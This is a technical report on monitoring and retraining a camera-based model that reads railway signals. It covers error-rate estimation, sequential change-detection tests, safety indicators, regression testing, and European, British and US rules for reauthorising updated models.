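Signalling records are the obvious source for counting approaches to red signals, because the interlocking, the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes, controls what each signal shows. Zhao, Stow and Harrison (2016), in *Estimating the frequency of trains approaching red signals*, used these records for the work behind RSSB's counting tool. They matched train movements to signal changes from Network Rail's public feed, which carried about 5.2 million such messages a day, and classified about 1.8 million approaches to 892 signals over three months. About 3.3% were approaches to a red signal. In another 5%, the signal was red at first but cleared before the train had to stop.

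The feed distinguishes only red from "proceed", so it would show when the model misread red as green, but not when it misread yellow as green. Its timestamps are accurate only to the second, so if a signal changes as the train approaches, the record may not show whether the model read it before or after the change.

Human reviewers can label every indication from the recorded images, but at ten seconds per signal, the 9,000 daily readings of the 20 trains in the earlier example would take 25 hours. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) aims to choose the sample that gives the most precise estimate of the error rate for a fixed number of labels. In stratified importance sampling, reviewers label a larger share of some groups than others and weight the results to compensate. If 1% of readings are of new housings, they could label all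 90 of those a day and one in 100 of the rest, about 180 in total. Each error found among the rest would then count as 100 errors, so the estimate for old housings would be rough.

A second sensor can label every reading immediately. It might be another camera or, at some French signals, the repeater in the cab. However, it can't reveal an error that both it and the model make.

A driver in the cab is probably the most reliable source of correct labels. Zhao and colleagues report that British trains passed 293 red signals in 2013/14. Scaling up their counts gives very roughly 3 to 11 million approaches to red signals a year, depending on whether the scaling uses signalling areas or signals. On that estimate, drivers pass one red signal in about 10,000 to 36,000, and some of these overruns result from slippery rails rather than misreadings. But a driver's actions only partly reveal how the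 driver read a signal, so an operator who wants exact labels has to ask drivers to confirm their readings, which is impossible on a driverless train.

### Wrong, missing and late labels

Zhao and colleagues compared 551 approaches in their database with a replay of the signaller's display. The two agreed on 526 approaches. The database lacked 21 and had the wrong label for 4, because the feed had dropped messages about signals. That is an error rate of about 0.8% among the 530 labelled approaches. At that rate, wrong labels would make about 68 of 9,000 correct readings a day look like errors, while a model that errs once in 10,000 signals would misread about one. The operator would have to send every mismatch to a human reviewer, which is practical for 70 images a day but not for 9,000.

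Missing labels can bias the measured error rate if they are not missing at random. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that the usual estimate counts errors only where labels exist, which causes a selection bias. Zhao and colleagues discarded 2.7% of records, partly because they didn't always know which signal belonged to which section of track. A list matching signals to track sections could easily omit a newly built gantry, and the monitor would then have no labels for the signals most likely to cause errors.

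Late labels delay the alarm. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier that handled 300 cases a day, with an alarm set to go off if its precision fell by more than 5%. The alarm went off soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, but it never went off during the simulation when labels took months or years to arrive, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes. Signalling records arrive much faster, but a week's review backlog would still leave 63,000 readings unlabelled. At an error rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴, which the earlier example reached when 1% of encounters were with new housings, the model would make about 38 misreadings in that week.

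*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves, for one type of sequential test, that the limit on false alarms still holds when labels are delayed, provided the delays are independent of the outcomes and the test processes labels in the order they arrive. Sending mismatches to reviewers makes the delay depend on the outcome, because correct readings get their labels at once and misreadings have to wait. The operator can avoid this problem by holding back each day's readings from the test until the reviewers have finished with that day's mismatches.

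### A test that runs continuously

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that repeating an ordinary significance test on an endless stream of data will eventually produce a false alarm, even if the model is perfectly stable. This would happen, for example, if an operator recalculated the error rate every evening and raised an alarm whenever it was significantly above the old one.

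Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a method that avoids this. Their monitor ignores changes that don't increase the error rate, and it works as follows:

1. Before the model enters service, developers calculate an upper limit U on its nominal error rate from a labelled test set. The limit may be wrong with probability δ₁.
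2. The operator chooses a tolerance ε, the increase that is still acceptable.
3. In service, the monitor keeps a running estimate of the error rate, the number of misreadings so far divided by the number of labelled readings.
4. After each new label, it calculates a lower confidence bound L on the true average error rate so far. This bound holds at every moment at once, so the probability that it is ever too high is at most δ₂.
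5. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as L > U + ε.

If the average error rate never rises by more than the tolerance ε, the probability of any false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂, however long the monitor runs. For the signal reader, U and ε could each be 10⁻⁴, so an alarm would mean that the average rate has exceeded the safety case's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The permanent guarantee requires a wider margin than a single test of the same size, so the operator waits longer for an alarm.

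The method needs independent readings but allows the error rate to drift. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and fed it altered ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them didn't consistently cause harm. Shifting and geometrically distorting them did, although this arguably looked like the mildest change. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. An input check might have flagged all of these changes.

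The running average responds slowly when a change comes late. Suppose the reader has made a million readings at an error rate of 10⁻⁴, which takes the fleet about 111 days, and the rate then jumps to 6 × 10⁻⁴. The average will take another 250,000 readings, or 28 days, to reach 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the lower bound will take longer.

### Testing by betting

Timans and colleagues monitor the current error rate instead of the average. Their method treats the test as a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the error rate is above a permitted level ε. After t readings, the capital is

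M = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε))

where z is 1 for a misreading and 0 for a correct reading, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. If the error rate stays at or below ε, no betting strategy makes the capital grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the monitor therefore raises the alarm at a capital of 20. The readings don't have to be independent, provided that the chance of an error never exceeds ε given everything that came before.

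In one experiment, researchers gradually mixed photographs of house numbers into a stream of photographs of ordinary objects and monitored a detector meant to flag them. They permitted an error rate of 10% and a false-alarm probability of 10%. When the monitor set its bets from the last 50 results, it detected violations after an average of 349 steps, with no false alarms. A simple average of the last 50 results took only 77 steps, but it exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate at 71% of the detector settings tested.

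Old evidence also slows down detection by betting, because the capital shrinks while the model is working well. In a test on records from a ship's gas turbine whose compressor gradually wore out, the average detection delay was 1,416 readings when the monitor used its whole history and 394 when it used only the last 50 readings.

### How many errors it takes

The likelihood-ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in 1945, is the special case in which the gambler knows what the new error rate would be. It divides the probability of the results under the new rate by their probability under the old one. For a rise from 10⁻⁴ to 6 × 10⁻⁴, each misreading multiplies this ratio by 6, and each correct reading multiplies it by 0.9994 / 0.9999, or about 0.9995. This is the betting formula with λ ≈ 5.

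If the error rate has risen to 6 × 10⁻⁴, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.0006 × ln 6 + 0.9994 × ln(0.9994 / 0.9999) ≈ 0.000575

per reading. Dividing ln 20 by this figure gives about 5,200 labelled signals, with about three errors among them. This is slightly too optimistic, because the ratio rises in jumps and usually overshoots 20. Allowing for the overshoot gives an average of about 6,400 signals and almost four errors.

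If the operator instead tracks new gantries separately and the model misreads 5% of their signals, the same division gives about 11 passages, but the overshoot matters much more. A single misreading multiplies the ratio by 500, so the first one triggers the alarm if it happens within 63 passages. At a 5% error rate, the first misreading takes 20 passages on average and has a 43% chance of happening within 11.

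The table gives the averages, including overshoot, for three cases. The last column assumes that the fleet makes 9,000 labelled readings a day, and that 90 of these are of new housings.

| Signals in the test | Rise in the error rate | Readings before the alarm | Errors among them | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | From 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ | About 84,000 | 17 | 9 |
| All | From 10⁻⁴ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ | About 6,400 | 4 | 0.7 |
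| New housings only | From 10⁻⁴ to 5% | About 20 | 1 | 0.2 |

Tracking new signal housings separately reveals a rise in the error rate sooner, because the old ones no longer dilute the errors. This requires a register of signal designs or a record of recent work to identify which signals are new.

These figures assume that the test starts when the change happens. If the test on all signals has already run for 30 days at the old error rate, its ratio will be so low that it takes about 150,000 extra readings, or 17 days, to recover. A test on a new gantry doesn't have this problem if it starts on the day the gantry enters service. Otherwise, the usual remedy is to reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe an equivalent approach, which starts a new test at every reading and raises an alarm when any of them does. But either approach weakens the guarantee, which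 now covers only the average time between false alarms. To guarantee an average of at least a year, the threshold has to rise from 20 to about 3.3 million. Detecting the rise to 6 × 10⁻⁴ would then take up to about 27,000 readings, or three days, with about 16 errors.

The test also assumes that the operator knows the new error rate. If a test is designed for a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴, its ratio tends to grow only when the true rate is above about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. At 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which already violates the safety case, the ratio tends to shrink and the test may never raise an alarm. The operator can run a second test for a smaller rise and average the two ratios, which at most doubles the ratio that either test needs to reach. Adaptive bets, such as those Timans and colleagues use, also remove the need to choose one new rate in advance. With any method, a smaller rise takes longer to detect. *Sequential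 change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method's expected delay is inversely related to the size of the increase.

The readings must be independent for these averages to hold. If low sun makes one old signal unreadable for an hour, several trains may misread it, and each misreading will multiply the ratio by 6. An alarm caused by these misreadings would indicate a real problem at that signal, but not a rise across the network. Conversely, a problem at a new gantry can go undetected if all 20 passages take place on one cloudy day and the model fails only in sunshine.

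### Making a few labels go further

If labels come from human reviewers, the fleet will have many more readings than labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add a second model that guesses the labels for the other readings. At each step, the monitor estimates the error rate as

η × (apparent error rate on unlabelled readings) + (true error rate on labelled readings) − η × (apparent error rate on labelled readings)

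An apparent error is a reading that differs from the second model's guess. The last two terms use the real labels to correct for wrong guesses, so the estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, as long as the labelled and unlabelled readings come from the same conditions. The monitor uses past data to set the weight η, which controls how much the estimate relies on the guesses.

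The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step and allowed a total false-alarm probability of up to 25%. In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the error rate passed its limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method using only the labelled images. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the error rate passed its limit at step 280, and the new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's. Guessed labels thus shortened the delay by about 20% in the image test and 12% in the question-answering test. Better guesses shortened it further, and the alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest labelling model tested.

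The gain could be smaller for signals. Zhang and colleagues show that guesses speed up detection only if they reduce random variation enough to offset a penalty for the estimate's wider range. Their worked example has an error rate of 50% and a limit of 42%, thousands of times higher than a signal reader's. Also, if both models misread a new housing in the same way, the errors won't show up in the guesses, only in the few real labels.

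Detecting a rise in errors without any labels requires stronger assumptions. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use the model's own uncertainty as a substitute for its errors, but the assumption that justifies this can't be checked without labels. They also warn that the method might take too long to raise an alarm where late detection has serious consequences. In Zhang and colleagues' image test, the method raised no alarm.

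### When each error is a hazard

A monitor that counts errors can detect a rise only after errors have happened. If the model is in control, any of the four misreadings before the alarm could be a carré read as green. At the European target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, a fleet of 20 trains running 15 hours a day is allowed one such failure in about 91 years. Even an alarm triggered by a single dangerous failure would come too late to show that the fleet is meeting its target.

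The operator can make the model's errors harmless by letting it read signals while a driver controls the train, as in the earlier example of the rebuilt gantry. The 20 or so passages needed to detect an unreliable model then endanger nobody. This works for changes the operator knows about, but keeping a driver in control permanently in case of an unannounced change would defeat the purpose of automation.

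Railways already learn from events that stop short of an accident. The British industry scores each signal passed at danger from 0 to 28, and each extra point means twice the risk. Zhao and colleagues note that only 16 of the 293 cases in 2013/14 scored 20 or more, which is considered potentially severe. The other 277 gave the industry evidence about the same kind of failure at much lower risk.

The number of cases alone doesn't show whether drivers are getting worse. RSSB's *2025* gives a more recent twelve-month total of 294 and explains that understanding the risk requires knowing how often trains approach red signals. The same applies to a signal reader's error count after a timetable change.

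For a signal reader, a near miss could be a wrong reading that the system corrects before the train has to brake, or one that another safeguard overrides. Disagreements between two readers can also help detect errors. If each reader independently misreads 5% of new housings, exactly one is wrong on 9.5% of passages and both are wrong on 0.25%. On average, the operator would see 38 disagreements for every joint error, and the first disagreement would come after about ten passages.

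But these warnings can be absent even when the readings are wrong. A new housing may cause both readers to make the same mistake in every frame, so there is no correction or disagreement. Low sun, on the other hand, may cause many brief disagreements without making the final reading less accurate. The operator therefore has to use real labels to check whether misreadings rise when near misses do.

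### Safety performance indicators

ANSI/UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to connect such measurements to the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that a safety performance indicator compares a measurement from the product's life with a threshold to determine whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. The indicators are meant to reveal safeguards that looked adequate during design but don't work in service. A signal reader could have the following indicators, with thresholds from the running example.

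| Measurement | Threshold | Claim that fails if the measurement crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound on the error rate | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | The model misreads no more signals than the safety case allows |
| Share of encounters with untested housings | 0.01% | Untested housings are too rare to break the overall error limit |
| Disagreements between two readers | Clearly above 2 in 10,000 signals | Each reader misreads at most one signal in 10,000 |
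| Readings without a usable label | Clearly above the usual level | The monitor has enough labels to detect a rise in time |

The error rate is a lagging indicator because it rises only after the model has misread something. The share of untested housings can cross its threshold before that happens, so it is a leading indicator.

Random variation can also push a measurement over its threshold. At an error rate of 10⁻⁴, the fleet would make two or more misreadings on about 23% of days, which puts the observed daily rate above 2 × 10⁻⁴ even though the true rate has not changed. A lower bound on the error rate that is valid at every moment avoids these false alarms but detects a real rise later. The share of untested housings is counted directly, so it can trigger a response immediately.

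## Testing, retraining and reauthorising the model after a change

When the share of untested signal housings crosses its threshold, the operator can retest the unchanged model on the new housing, ask the developer to retrain it, or narrow the scope of use so that the model no longer controls trains at those signals. Only narrowing the scope takes effect immediately, so an operator would normally do that first and lift the restriction after a successful retest.

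| Response | Old evidence that stays valid | New evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the scope of use | Error limits for the conditions that remain | Proof that trains stay within the smaller scope |
| Retest the unchanged model | All limits for old housings | A limit for the new housing |
| Retrain the model | Test images and labels, but not the test results | Limits for old and new housings |

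If the operator excludes only the new housing, the old limit still holds, because the test set had no images of that housing. Excluding a condition that the test covered weakens the evidence. Suppose the original test had 29,956 error-free readings, 30% of them at night. If the operator stops using the model at night, only 20,969 readings still count, and they support a limit of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴. The model reads daytime signals as well as before, but the testers need about 9,000 more error-free daytime readings to restore the old limit.

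### How many readings a retest needs

With the earlier limits of 10⁻⁴ for old housings and 2 × 10⁻⁴ overall, the highest acceptable error rate e on a new housing depends on its share s of encounters:

(1 − s) × 10⁻⁴ + s × e = 2 × 10⁻⁴, so e = 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴/s

If new housings have a 1% share, the model is allowed to misread up to 1.01% of them, and 296 independent readings without an error support that limit at 95% confidence. Since the old limit also has a 5% chance of being wrong, confidence in the overall figure is only 90%. To reach 95% overall, the testers could demonstrate each limit at 97.5% confidence, which takes 364 error-free readings of new housings and about 36,900 of old ones.

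The allowance shrinks as crews install more of the new housings.

| Share of encounters with the new housing | Highest acceptable error rate on it | Error-free readings needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 1.01% | 296 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 2,722 |
| 50% | 0.03% | 9,985 |
| 100% | 0.02% | 14,978 |

A retest that was large enough when the housing was rare therefore becomes too small if the infrastructure manager adopts the design as its standard. Other new designs count against the same error allowance. If a second housing also reaches 1% of encounters, the model may misread no more than 0.51% of each, and the testers need 586 error-free readings per design.

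A safety authority could instead require the new housing to meet the old limit of 10⁻⁴ on its own, which takes 29,956 readings. The 20 trains in the earlier example pass 90 new housings a day when these make up 1% of the signals they pass, so they would need 333 days for this test and just over three days for the 296-reading test. Testing a separate limit for each dangerous output would take much longer. If 5% of the signals with new housings show a carré, the trains would collect 296 carrés in about 66 days and 29,956 in about 18 years.

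The smaller test is enough to check the model's average performance across the network, but a model could pass it while being a hundred times worse on new housings than on old ones. Passengers on a branch line where every signal has the new housing would bear all of that extra risk. The stricter test protects them and stays valid however common the new housing becomes.

### A signal that every train misreads

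On a network with 40,000 signals that trains meet equally often, a 1% share means 400 signals with the new housing. A 1% error rate on them satisfies the overall limit whether the model misreads each one once in a hundred passages or reads 396 of them perfectly and misreads the other four every time, perhaps because of what stands behind them.

The four signals would be far more dangerous than one would expect from the average. If 20 trains a day approached one of them, 5% of them while it was red, and the model always mistook that red for green, about one train a day would pass the signal at danger.

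Testers can look for signals that the model always misreads by counting how many signals they have checked, instead of how many readings the model has made. One correct reading is enough to rule a signal out. If they check 180 of the 400 signals, chosen at random, and the model reads each one correctly, they can be 95% confident that there are no more than four signals it always misreads. Checking all 400 would be better, and it is practical because trains have to pass them anyway. One pass per signal may still not reveal errors that occur only in low sun or only when the signal shows red.

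### Few gantries give few independent examples

Most retests will happen early, when crews have installed only a few of the new signals. Three hundred readings of the four signals on one gantry amount to 75 readings of each. If readings of the same signal have a correlation of 0.1, the correction used earlier for video frames reduces the 300 to the equivalent of about 36 independent readings, which support a limit of 8% instead of 1%. At a correlation of 0.5, the 300 are equivalent to only eight independent readings, and the limit is about 32%.

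Recording more train passes at the same signals hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.1, readings from four signals are equivalent to at most 40 independent readings, however many trains pass. To reach the equivalent of 296, testers need 35 signals if trains pass each one 50 times, and at least 30 even with unlimited passes.

These limits apply to the housing wherever crews install it. Repeated passages are the right evidence for a claim about only one gantry, as long as they cover the weather and light in which trains will use it. An operator could therefore clear the new housing one location at a time, which suits slow renewal but requires a trial at every site.

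### What retraining does to the old evidence

If the model fails the retest, the developer will probably retrain it with images of the new housing. Because retraining can change how the model reads any signal, the old test results don't apply to the new version. A network trained further on new images alone can lose much of what it learned from the old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Developers reduce this effect by mixing old images into the new training data, but the model may still read some old signals differently.

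A small loss of accuracy on old signals can keep a retrained model above the safety case's limit despite a large gain on new ones. Suppose retraining cuts the error rate on new housings from 5% to 0.1% but raises it on old housings from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. If new housings make up 1% of signals, the overall error rate falls from about 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.08 × 10⁻⁴. That is almost three times lower but still exceeds the limit, and almost all the remaining errors are on old housings.

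The developer can test the retrained model on the old test images, as long as none of them were used in training. But each reuse of the set gives another version a chance to pass by luck. To have 95% confidence in all the results when ten versions share one set, the developer needs 99.5% confidence in each version's error limit. That takes about 53,000 error-free readings per version instead of 29,956. This calculation assumes that the developer learns nothing from earlier results. If engineers adjust the training to fix the failures, the set no longer gives an unbiased error rate.

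New images are also scarce. When only four signals have the new housing, each signal the developer uses for training leaves one fewer for testing.

### Comparing the old and new versions

A regression test, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work, can carry part of the old evidence over to the retrained model. If the retrained model misreads a signal, either the old model misread it too or the error is new. Therefore

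R_retrained ≤ R_old + r

where r is the share of signals that the old model reads correctly and the retrained one misreads. The developer already has a limit on R_old and needs to demonstrate only a limit on r.

Finding the errors that a new version of the model introduces takes few labels. EPSF wants trains to record the model's input for accident inquiries, and the developer can run the old and new versions on these recordings. Only readings on which the two versions disagree can be new errors. In 100 days, the 20 trains make 900,000 readings. If the versions disagree on three in 10,000, human reviewers have to check only 270.

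Suppose the reviewers find 20 new errors on old housings. If the readings are independent, the rate of new errors, r, is at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence, so the error limit for old housings rises from 10⁻⁴ to 1.32 × 10⁻⁴. If the new housing has a 1% share, its allowed error rate is then 0.69%, and the retest grows from 296 to 433 readings. Because the result combines three limits, each at 95% confidence, the overall confidence is at least 85%. The recordings must cover the whole scope of use, since a comparison made in summer gives little information about new errors in snow.

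The retrained model may also correct old errors, which raises the question of whether these gains can offset the 20 new errors. Walter and Hegemann (2024) discuss a similar question for Deutsche Bahn's ARGO project in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*. A robot with five cameras photographs the underside of trains, and software would look for damage. For a set period, the system and a maintenance worker are to inspect the same trains so that engineers can compare what each misses. Defects found only by the machine could arguably make up for those found only by the worker, perhaps only where both defects affect functions with the same safety grade. Walter and Hegemann leave the method to future research.

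For a model that reads railway signals, corrected errors should at least offset only new errors of the same type. Correcting ten green signals that the old model read as yellow makes trains more punctual, but it can't compensate for one carré (an absolute stop signal) that the new model reads as green.

### Simulated images of the new housing

A developer who has four real signals could render 30,000 images of the new housing in every kind of weather before crews install the first one. ARGO has a similar shortage of real examples because broken train parts are rare. Walter and Hegemann consider synthetic images essential for testing its software, but they set conditions for using them. Qualified staff should inspect the images. Engineers should compare them with real ones using measures of similarity and perceived quality, and classifiers designed to detect artificial images. The labels must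 follow the same rules as those for real images.

They also want the training and test images to be generated with different techniques. Otherwise the model could learn a peculiarity of the generator, such as the way it draws the glow around a lamp, and score well on test images with the same peculiarity. The test would then overstate the model's accuracy on real signals.

Simulation makes it easier to cover unusual combinations of conditions. Six attributes, such as weather, sun height and distance, with five values each, give 15,625 combinations. A well-chosen set of 25 scenes can include every pair of values from different attributes at least once. Walter and Hegemann cite case studies in which many software failures came from one attribute or a combination of two, so such a set finds faults efficiently. The results don't give an error rate, because trains don't meet the 25 scenes equally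 often.

The error rate is the hardest thing to establish by simulation. If the model reads 30,000 independent simulated signals correctly, the limit of 10⁻⁴ applies only to simulated signals. The error rate on real signals could be higher by the share that the model misreads despite reading their simulated counterparts correctly. Showing that this share is at most 1% takes about 300 real signals, as many as it would take to show directly that the model misreads at most 1% of real signals.

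The safe.trAIn project couldn't demonstrate that the gap between synthetic and real data was small enough for its obstacle detector. Zeller and Schnitzer report that methods exist for measuring the gap and that the project developed a theoretical argument for handling it, but they knew of no publication that had shown the gap to be small enough.

An error on a simulated image is still useful because it gives testers something specific to check on a real signal. Walter and Hegemann also mention physical methods, such as attaching foreign objects to a train or deliberately damaging a part. The equivalent for signals would be to mount real housings on temporary posts at many places. This would cost more than rendering, but it would provide independent backgrounds and leave no doubt that the housing looks real.

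### The safe.trAIn development cycle

*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes how the safe.trAIn team planned to make retraining routine. MLOps is the practice of developing and operating learned models in one continuous cycle. Railway suppliers normally update safety software at intervals of months or years because reassessment takes a long time. The team expected a learned model to need updates throughout its life, since its training data can't cover every rare case.

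It lists three triggers for an update: anomalies in operation, changes in the operating environment, and new legislation, for example when a new test case becomes mandatory. A new signal housing is an environmental change, though an operator who hadn't heard about it might first notice it as an anomaly.

Each update then passes through these stages:

1. Engineers prepare and check the data, then retrain the model and test it on its own.
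2. They integrate it with the conventional software and run the combination in simulation.
3. They install it on the real computer and connect the physical sensors.
4. On real test tracks, the new version first runs in shadow mode, so that it processes what the sensors record but controls nothing.
5. If the results are good, it controls the train in further tests.
6. Independent assessors review the safety case before the new version enters service.

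During operation, the train collects data and monitors for new situations, which can start the next update cycle. The model doesn't change between updates, so this process is compatible with EPSF's requirement to freeze it in service.

Zeller and Schnitzer report that by 2025 the project had implemented the process with version-control software and automated much of the evidence. Experts still had to judge some results, including three-dimensional charts of data quality. Process evidence such as design reviews also needs people.

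Independent assessment may be the hardest step to speed up, and a supplier that can retrain in a week gains little if each assessment takes a year. Zeller and colleagues list as open questions how to adapt a safety case automatically when the data or the scope of use changes, and how assessors can reuse earlier results for a changed system. The comparison of old and new versions on recorded images would partly answer the second question, but only if assessors accepted it.

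### When a change needs risk assessment

Under Regulation 402/2013, the European rules on railway risk assessment, the company that proposes a change first decides whether the change affects safety and, if so, whether it is significant. It considers how bad a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, whether anyone can monitor and reverse it, and what small changes came before it. For a significant change, the company carries out the full risk assessment and appoints an independent assessment body. Otherwise, it documents the reasons for its decision.

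The rule on preceding changes could require companies to keep a running total of new signal housings. Reversibility is of limited help, because an operator can reinstall the previous model within hours, but that model has no demonstrated accuracy on the new housing either.

Retraining a signal reader would probably count as a significant change at first, because a failure could be catastrophic and the technology is new to railways. For old signals, the company could use the previous version as a reference system, since that version already has a record under the same conditions. For the new housing, the company would have to estimate the risk explicitly. ARGO also did this, after Walter and Hegemann found neither a sufficient rulebook nor a comparable system in long use.

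### When a changed train needs a new authorisation

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/797* (2016) requires a new authorisation for a renewed or upgraded vehicle if certain technical parameters leave their permitted range, the technical specifications require it, or the work may adversely affect the vehicle's overall safety level. Retraining would most likely fall under the last condition, because a retrained model may read old signals less accurately, and a developer can hardly rule this out before running a regression test.

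The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/545* (2018) divides changes to an authorised vehicle type into four categories.

| Change | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| No deviation from the technical files | Nothing further; the authorisation stays valid |
| Deviation from the files, but no effect on basic design characteristics | Carry out any new checks and update the files |
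| New basic design characteristics that don't meet the criteria for a new authorisation | Update the files and register a new version |
| Change that meets the criteria | Apply for a new authorisation |

A developer with good regression results could argue that a retrained model belongs in the second category. The company that manages the change chooses the category itself. If that company doesn't hold the type authorisation and modifies existing vehicles, it must notify the authorising body. The body then has four months to demand an application if it finds the category wrong or the information insufficient.

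Replacing a part during maintenance needs no authorisation if the new part has identical functions and performance. A workshop might therefore treat a new camera as equivalent because it has the same resolution and frame rate, even if its colours differ enough to affect the model. To prevent this, the authorisation file would have to define "identical performance" by the accuracy of the complete reader.

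None of these categories covers a change beside the track, because the train stays the same. The directive has a separate test for trackside works, in which the national safety authority decides whether they need a new authorisation, partly by considering whether they could make "the subsystem concerned" less safe. A new housing may make the signalling safer for drivers but unreadable to a model on a train, so both tests could fail to catch the problem.

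Under the rules, a holder must tell the authorising body about changes in EU law that affect the authorisation's validity. UNIFE (2026), the association of European rail suppliers, advises holders to check whether they need a renewed or new authorisation. These rules contain no equivalent duty for changes in what the train's cameras record.

An applicant could fill that gap through the conditions for use attached to an authorisation. One condition could limit the model to controlling the train only at signals whose designs are on a list of those that have passed a specified test. A new housing would then be excluded until it passed a retest, when the operator could add it to the list without altering the train. This seems to be the closest the present rules come to allowing a pre-agreed path, but it works only if the model is unchanged, and an authority would have to accept a list that grows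 over time.

### How long reauthorisation takes

Once an application is complete, the authority has four months to decide, but the whole process takes longer. CER's *Simplification of the European Vehicle Authorisation Process* (2026), a position paper from the association of European railway companies, cites a survey in which authorising an upgraded trainset took one to four years, including preparing the documents. The survey covered trains fitted with European signalling equipment, so a software update might be quicker. CER also represents companies that want faster approvals.

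At 1,200 to 1,900 renewals a year, Britain would replace between 1,200 and 7,600 signals in one to four years. If all the replacements had the new housing, they would make up 3% to 19% of Britain's signals before the authority approved the retrained model, and a retest designed for a 1% share would be too small.

Fleets with several types of train face another delay because each type needs its own application. CER describes a radio modification in France that affected 132 types of vehicle. Engineers grouped them into 12 configurations for the technical assessment but still had to file 132 applications. A signal reader used on many types of train would also need a separate application for each type whenever an update needed approval.

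CER proposes that accredited companies certify their own changes up to an agreed scope, subject to periodic outside audits. Major modifications would still need independent technical assessment. CER says aviation has worked this way for decades. The proposal is only an industry request for now, but if lawmakers adopted it, a developer with an approved retraining process might be able to release limited updates without a separate authorisation.

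### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has a rule for planned updates, but it doesn't apply directly to trains. Most of the Act's high-risk rules don't apply to systems covered by the railway directive and certain other product laws. Instead, the Act requires the European Commission to take the technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future railway specifications. Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, has a direct role under the Act for cableways but is only preparing for potential responsibilities in rail.

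Amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, which names the aviation and machinery regulations as the other laws affected. The railway directive is not on that list or in the title of the amending regulation given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so the indirect arrangement for trains appears to continue. The amendments also delay the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and until 2028 for the rest, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator.

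Where the high-risk rules do apply directly, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn in service are not substantial if the provider determined and documented them in advance. A developer who occasionally retrains a frozen model would have to rely on the general definition, which also excludes planned changes.

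Future railway specifications may not include this path. The Commission must take into account the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, but the rule on new assessments is in a different part of the Act. The Commission could therefore adopt the accuracy requirements for trains and leave the existing authorisation rules to govern updates.

### Britain's plan for AI on the railway

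ORR's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) rules out new technology-specific regulation. The regulator intends to apply existing law in a way that is compatible with AI, and the plan mentions no procedure for approving updates in advance.

Two of ORR's actions could still affect retrained models. ORR planned to update its guidance on how the British railway safety regulations and the common risk-assessment method apply to AI by the end of December 2026. The new guidance would be a good place to explain when retraining counts as a significant change. By the end of March 2027, ORR also plans to report on whether regulatory sandboxes (supervised, time-limited trials) could help where a different approach to regulation might be useful. A signal reader that needs regular updates would be a good candidate for such a trial.

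A separate action concerns the use of AI in the authorisation process, mostly software that helps applicants prepare evidence and officials assess it. Faster paperwork would shorten the wait for each update, but the same updates would still need approval.

### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for authorising changes to a model. Congress gave predetermined change control plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled medical devices in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications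 without a new application if it follows the agreed method. Significant changes outside the plan still need a new application.

| Rules | When a change needs fresh approval or assessment | Pre-agreed path for a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 402/2013 | The proposer judges it significant | None |
| EU vehicle authorisation | It may reduce the vehicle's safety, or meets another criterion | None; smaller changes need no new authorisation |
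| EU AI Act | It is a substantial modification | Yes, but not directly for trains |
| ORR's 2026 plan | Existing law continues to apply | None mentioned |
| FDA change control plans | It falls outside the authorised plan | Yes |

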